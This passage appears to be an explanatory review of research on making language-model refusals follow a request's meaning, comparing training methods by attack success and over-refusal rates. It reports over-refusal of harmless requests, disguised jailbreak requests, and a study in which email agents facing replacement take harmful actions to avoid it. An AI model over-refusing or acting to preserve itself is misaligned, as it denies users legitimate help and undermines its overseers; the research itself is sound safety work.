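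This shows that the activations carry information from both parts, but not that the models combined it. When the researchers processed the picture and the text separately, a probe given both sets of activations still succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups. This probe can only add a score for the picture to a score for the text, like the points for the campfire and the question about hands. Adding works here because only one of the four combinations is harmful. The researchers also didn't test whether the models refused.

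### The same test in words

A model can fail a safety test because it misreads the picture, for example by mistaking a campfire for a radiator, even if it understands the danger of burns. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by replacing pictures with written descriptions in requests whose picture and text are harmful only together. GPT-4o was about equally safe either way, but MiniCPM, an open model, was safer with text alone, so some of its unsafe answers probably came from difficulty with pictures. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also includes text-only versions of its picture tests.

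But a text version is a weaker test of how models handle harmful combinations of harmless parts. "Can I put my hands on a campfire to warm them?" describes the whole danger in one sentence, and a model may have been trained on many sentences like it.

A better text-only test would combine actions, targets and purposes that are ordinary by themselves, so that the right response to each action depends on its target or purpose. The tool-calling study by Nawal and colleagues tested combinations of topic, operation and detail, but its topics were harmful by themselves. The four pill requests have the right structure, but a full test would need hundreds of such groups from different areas of life, and would give a model credit only if it handled every request in a group correctly.

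## Which changes to training make refusal follow meaning more closely?

Refusal follows meaning more closely when training makes a model work out what is wrong with a request, for example by having it give specific reasons instead of a stock refusal. Adding examples of the kinds of requests the model gets wrong also helps. Adding refusals of past-tense requests, varied grammatical forms and matched harmless requests worked in earlier experiments, but the benefit is most certain for requests similar to the added examples.

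### Better judgment or just more refusals

A change to training can lower the attack success rate simply by making a model refuse more of everything. To separate this from better judgment, we can borrow a measure from psychology called d-prime. Suppose that a model refuses any request whose score is above some threshold, and that harmful and harmless requests both have bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same spread. If the model refuses a share $R_h$ of harmful requests and a share $R_b$ of harmless ones, then the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

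$$d' = z(R_h) - z(R_b)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(84\%) \approx 1$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of about 2. So does one that refuses 97.7% and 50%, because it has the same scores and a lower threshold. Only a model that distinguishes the two kinds of request better has a higher $d'$.

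Real scores won't fit these assumptions exactly, and many studies count harmful answers rather than refusals. The values of $d'$ below are calculated by counting every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, so they are rough and only comparable within a study.

### Dropping the stock refusal

A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers tested what each part teaches. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the form of the answers to the harmful ones. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

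| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest questions not properly answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 61% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 52% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 56% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then a reason | 45% | 2% |
| Reason, then a stock refusal | 40% | 4% |
| Reason only | 29% | 6% |
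| Reason only, naming the requested act | 20% | 5% |

Every version of the model trained on the same harmful requests, so better coverage can't explain the drop from 61% to 20%. The model answered slightly more harmful requests, but $d'$ still rose from about 1.8 to 2.5. On four benchmarks that include disguised requests, models trained on reasons alone gave harmful answers about as often as models trained on stock refusals with reasons (20% and 21% on average for Llama).

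A stock refusal probably causes trouble because it is the same for every harmful request, so the model can learn when to write "I'm sorry" from any cue those requests share. To predict an answer that begins by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use what the request is about. "Thank you for asking!" is not a refusal, but in the safety examples it always introduced a reason to decline. The model could therefore learn to write it in response to the same shared cues and then decline.

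The researchers also looked for the words in 79 harmless XSTest questions that most affected how certain the model was of its first token. After training with stock refusals, these words carried the question's meaning in only 9% of cases and were otherwise risky-sounding or empty. After training on reasons alone, they carried the meaning in 99% of cases.

The study's keyword experiment gives weaker support. The researchers put the stock refusal only on answers to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When the word was "money", the share for "money" questions fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in each version that targeted a different word, so most of the drop had a cause other than targeting "money". Each share is based on 50 questions, so the drop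 for "kill", from 82% to 76%, is a difference of three questions.

### The opening words of an answer

Stock refusals usually come at the start of an answer, which is also where safety training changes a model most. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared the next-token probabilities of a base model and its safety-trained version at each point in answers to harmful requests. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, was about 1.8 at the start and about 0.5 roughly twenty tokens later.

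Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because all later tokens depend on them. A simpler explanation may be that even a base model would usually continue with a refusal after "I'm sorry, but I can't", so training has little left to change in the tokens that follow.

They also penalized the tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the safety-trained model did. When testers had already written the start of a harmful answer, this lowered the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. The model became much better at recovering from a bad start, but that is a different skill from judging the request. A model could recover well and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

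A base model might already be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones if its answer starts the right way. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B the first few tokens of its answer to each XSTest question and let it write the rest. Starting with "I'm sorry" made it refuse harmful and harmless questions alike. One opening that contained "Okay" made its refusals more selective, closer to those of the finished chat models, and only 0.2% of its answers to harmful questions contained harmful content. When the opening used the same word with different spacing and punctuation, the share was 42.4%.

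The selective opening came from a search for openings that improve the model's mathematics. In the data from the last part of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples, so the opening probably leads the model to reason about the question before answering. In one answer, the model recognized that a harmful question was about something illegal.

The weights were the same throughout, so the base model could already make much of the distinction that refusal training is meant to teach. However, it had learned this from data that included refusals as well as ordinary web text, and its internal representations of answers that began with "I'm sorry" resembled those of the refusals.

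Pretraining may also limit how selective refusal can become. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on two copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. Refusal training reused the parts of the network that had performed that task. When pretraining balanced the two tasks, they shared some of those parts, which seems to be why the models also refused the other task. If something similar happens in large language models, refusal training would be least effective at separating requests that the model already handles in the same way.

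### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Training only on harmful examples does little to keep a model from refusing harmless requests. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers fine-tuned six models on refusals for five kinds of harm, using about 700 examples each time. The models then refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones.

Boundary pairs are an attempt to fix this. Both requests in a pair have the same topic, but one asks for something the model should refuse and the other for something it should provide. In *Safety for Whom?*, the topic was politics, and the model had to refuse propaganda and targeted manipulation while still answering factual questions about the same election. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on tens of thousands of refused political requests, with and without about 5,000 harmless counterparts. They then tested it on 1,539 new pairs:

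| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless counterparts | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 |
| With harmless counterparts | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 |

The model refused slightly fewer harmful requests, but it became much better at telling them apart from harmless ones. It did more than memorize the added examples, because the test pairs came from a separate collection of political requests. However, the same procedure turned both collections into pairs, and the researchers had not finished checking them for near-duplicates. They also tested pairs on only one topic. A model could learn to answer neutral questions about politics without getting better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests about other topics, such as medicines.

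The experiment also had no control group with 5,000 harmless political requests that were not matched to harmful ones, so some of the gain may come from including any harmless political requests, matched or not. The trigger study gives some reason to think close matching matters, since looser matches there did no better than ordinary instructions.

The researchers also changed the source of the helpful answers. They first used another model's answers to a general set of harmless requests, then replaced them with Qwen3's own answers after checking that it had complied. This reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, but harmful answers rose modestly. If the other model's answers had a recognizable style, Qwen3 could have learned to be helpful in that style without learning which requests deserve help. However, the researchers changed the source and the checking together, so either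 could be responsible for the improvement.

### Reasoning before answering

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 and used it for its o1 and o3 models. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, developers give a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy for that kind of request, and tell it to consult the policy. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model removes examples with unsafe answers. The developers then fine-tune on the remaining examples, leaving out the policy, so the trained model has to learn the policy well enough to reason about it without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correctly choosing whether to refuse.

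This could help with unfamiliar requests because the model practises applying a general policy to particular facts. But the model might instead learn to write reasoning that sounds like a policy discussion while still refusing based on surface similarity.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) compared a simpler version, which they call reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, with ordinary SFT. Both used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples, but the reasoning version included an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful before each decision. They also tested ORPO, a preference method that trains on a good answer while making it more likely relative to a bad one. All training started from base models.

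| Model and training | ASR, disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | ASR, plain and disguised requests (StrongREJECT) | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
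| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning lowered over-refusal, the rate at which models refuse harmless requests, by 17 to 38 points and also lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT. The value of $d'$ calculated from these two rates rose from 0.2 to 1.7 for Llama, from 0.9 to 3.8 for Gemma and from 1.1 to 2.4 for Qwen, as we'd expect if the models had become better at judging requests. But reasoning made little difference to the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, so the models had not become much better at recognizing harmful requests when they were disguised.

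ORPO did better on the disguised requests, but this isn't a fair comparison of methods. ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 examples to train with it.

The over-refusal figures may also be too low for the reasoning models. Nguyen and colleagues detected refusals by keyword matching, and a model that gives an explanation first may refuse without using any of the keywords. The reasoning version of Gemma also did worse on general knowledge, scoring roughly 10 to 15 points below the SFT version on 200 questions.

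Nguyen and colleagues also found that, inside all three models, the refusal directions produced by SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to change how the model arrives at a refusal, though a different direction isn't necessarily better.

### Teaching the principles first

Developers can also explain the principles before showing examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave. After pretraining, they trained models on varied artificial documents discussing the spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations in which an assistant followed it.

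In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The models generalized differently from the same examples because they had learned different reasons for the preferences.

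In an experiment closer to safety, Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models on short conversations and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. This setting is much further from the training data than a reworded request, because the agents work through long tasks with tools and have to notice the ethical problem themselves.

| Model | Harmful actions without this training | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
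|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The method in the middle column is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning. With much more fine-tuning data, up to 80,000 examples, it matched midtraining on Qwen3. Both rates were then close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference.

The content of the spec mattered too. Some models given only rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In Qwen 2.5, explaining the values behind the rules reduced the rate of this behavior from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reports that fine-tuning on conversations gave the model traits that carried over well to unfamiliar situations.

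None of this measures refusal directly. A model that won't leak secrets to save itself may still refuse to answer a harmless question, such as where to buy a can of coke.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, also found that the effect can be fragile. Their models chose crews for fictional trading ships, either by following a charter or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. When the methods led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter lowered that rate to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter when asked. Similarly,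 some models identify a request as misconduct but still help with it.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could replace missing examples. The charter had seven rules, and the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air acted in line with the other two rules 19% of the time without midtraining on the charter and 53% of the time with it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. The improvement shrank when the researchers also replaced worked examples of those two rules in the midtraining documents with descriptions.

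Descriptions helped the models apply rules that had no examples in the fine-tuning data, but not reliably. This matters for refusal because developers can't write examples of every kind of harm. The charter was fictional, though, whereas models learn a great deal about theft and poison in pretraining, so they may need fewer examples to apply rules about those.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

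In the methods described so far, the model decides whether a request deserves help. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that this makes refusal depend too much on how the user's intentions sound. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more like a plan.

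Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards an answer according to

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of the safety policy to 1 for a fully safe answer, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe, but if its helpfulness is only 0.1, it earns 0.1. Declining the dangerous details while offering useful general advice might earn 0.6. Unlike the reward that Latif and colleagues used, this one applies the same formula to every request, so nobody has to label requests as harmful or harmless beforehand.

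Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version given safe-completion training was safer than the other on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

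Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the answers from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%. Reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings do not depend on the company's definition of safety.

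OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher than o3 on safety for requests that could have harmless or harmful uses. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

Training that judges the model's answer should make the wording of the request matter less, but Yuan and colleagues don't report systematically testing requests that ask for the same information in different words. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that the past tense made GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5, less safe. If GPT-5.1 had the same kind of training, that training did not remove the effect of tense.

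The approach also changes what counts as an error. A partial answer to a harmless question may leave out what the user needed without being an outright refusal. An over-refusal rate based on refusal phrases would miss this, so the helpfulness scores are more informative here.

### Connecting refusal to the harm signal

*HARC* trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions become active together. For each training request, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations pointed along each direction, giving two cosine similarities, $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$. The loss on a harmful request is

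$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

which is zero once both similarities reach a margin $m$. On a harmless request, it is

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

which is zero once neither is positive. Similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the model sometimes recognizes harm only while writing it. Further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its harmless answers close to the original ones.

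The method is meant to couple the two signals, but no term in these formulas links them. The connection comes from the examples, in which both signals should rise or fall together. After training, the two directions became more alike in the targeted layers.

They compared HARC with SFT on the same examples and with DPO on different ones. The table averages attack success over four kinds of disguise:

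| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Over-refusal (XSTest) | $d'$ | Qwen 2.5 7B: ASR | Over-refusal (XSTest) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 1.4 | 63.2% | 9.1% | 1.0 |
| SFT | 15.7% | 23.9% | 1.7 | 25.7% | 33.9% | 1.1 |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 1.5 | 32.4% | 16.5% | 1.4 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.1 | 13.3% | 2.6% | 3.1 |

DPO gave Llama a very low attack success rate, but $d'$ hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds. SFT had much the same effect on Qwen. HARC reduced both attack success and over-refusal. SFT used the same examples as HARC but lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original ones. That term may account for some of HARC's advantage, but it can't easily explain why over-refusal fell below the original models' rates.

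HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists. Disguising harmful requests as computer code made both models' activations look much like those for harmless requests, and HARC cut the attack success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rate for the same disguise fell further, from 69% to 24%. Further training on only about 160 harmful examples removed the safeguard.

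### Distance from the training data

The studies differ in how far their tests are from the training data, and this affects how much their results say about generalization.

| Change to training | Harmful help, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons instead of stock refusals (*Refuse without Refusal*, Llama 3.1 8B) | 2% to 5% | 61% to 20% | New requests, including harmless look-alikes |
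| Harmless counterparts (*Safety for Whom?*, Qwen3 8B) | 8% to 12% of harmful requests not refused | 33% to 4% | New requests on the same topic |
| Reasoning before answering (Nguyen and colleagues, three models) | 7–34% to 4–8% | 36–62% to 1–43% | New requests and disguises |
| Principles before examples (Li and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B) | 68% to 5%, for harmful actions | Not measured | Long tasks with tools instead of short conversations |
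| Safe-completions (Yuan and colleagues, controlled comparison) | 13% to 10%, by human rating | Not measured as a rate | Real user prompts, at an unknown distance |
| Coupled signals (*HARC*, Llama 3.1 8B) | 43% to 9% | 11% to 4% | New requests and disguises |

The studies started from models that are too different for the methods to be ranked. Some began with base models and others with finished chat models, and the "before" figures for reasons, reasoning and safe-completions come from models with another kind of safety training. For four of the six changes, only the researchers who proposed them have reported these results. The other two are reasoning, where Nguyen and colleagues tested methods that others had developed, and midtraining, which Baines and colleagues tested independently with less encouraging results.

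Developers could combine several of these changes, since they affect different parts of training, but the benefits may not add up. Adding DPO to HARC lowered Llama's average attack success rate from 9.2% to 1.5%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 3.5% to 10.0%. In Qwen, adding DPO raised the attack success rate from 13.3% to 26.0%.
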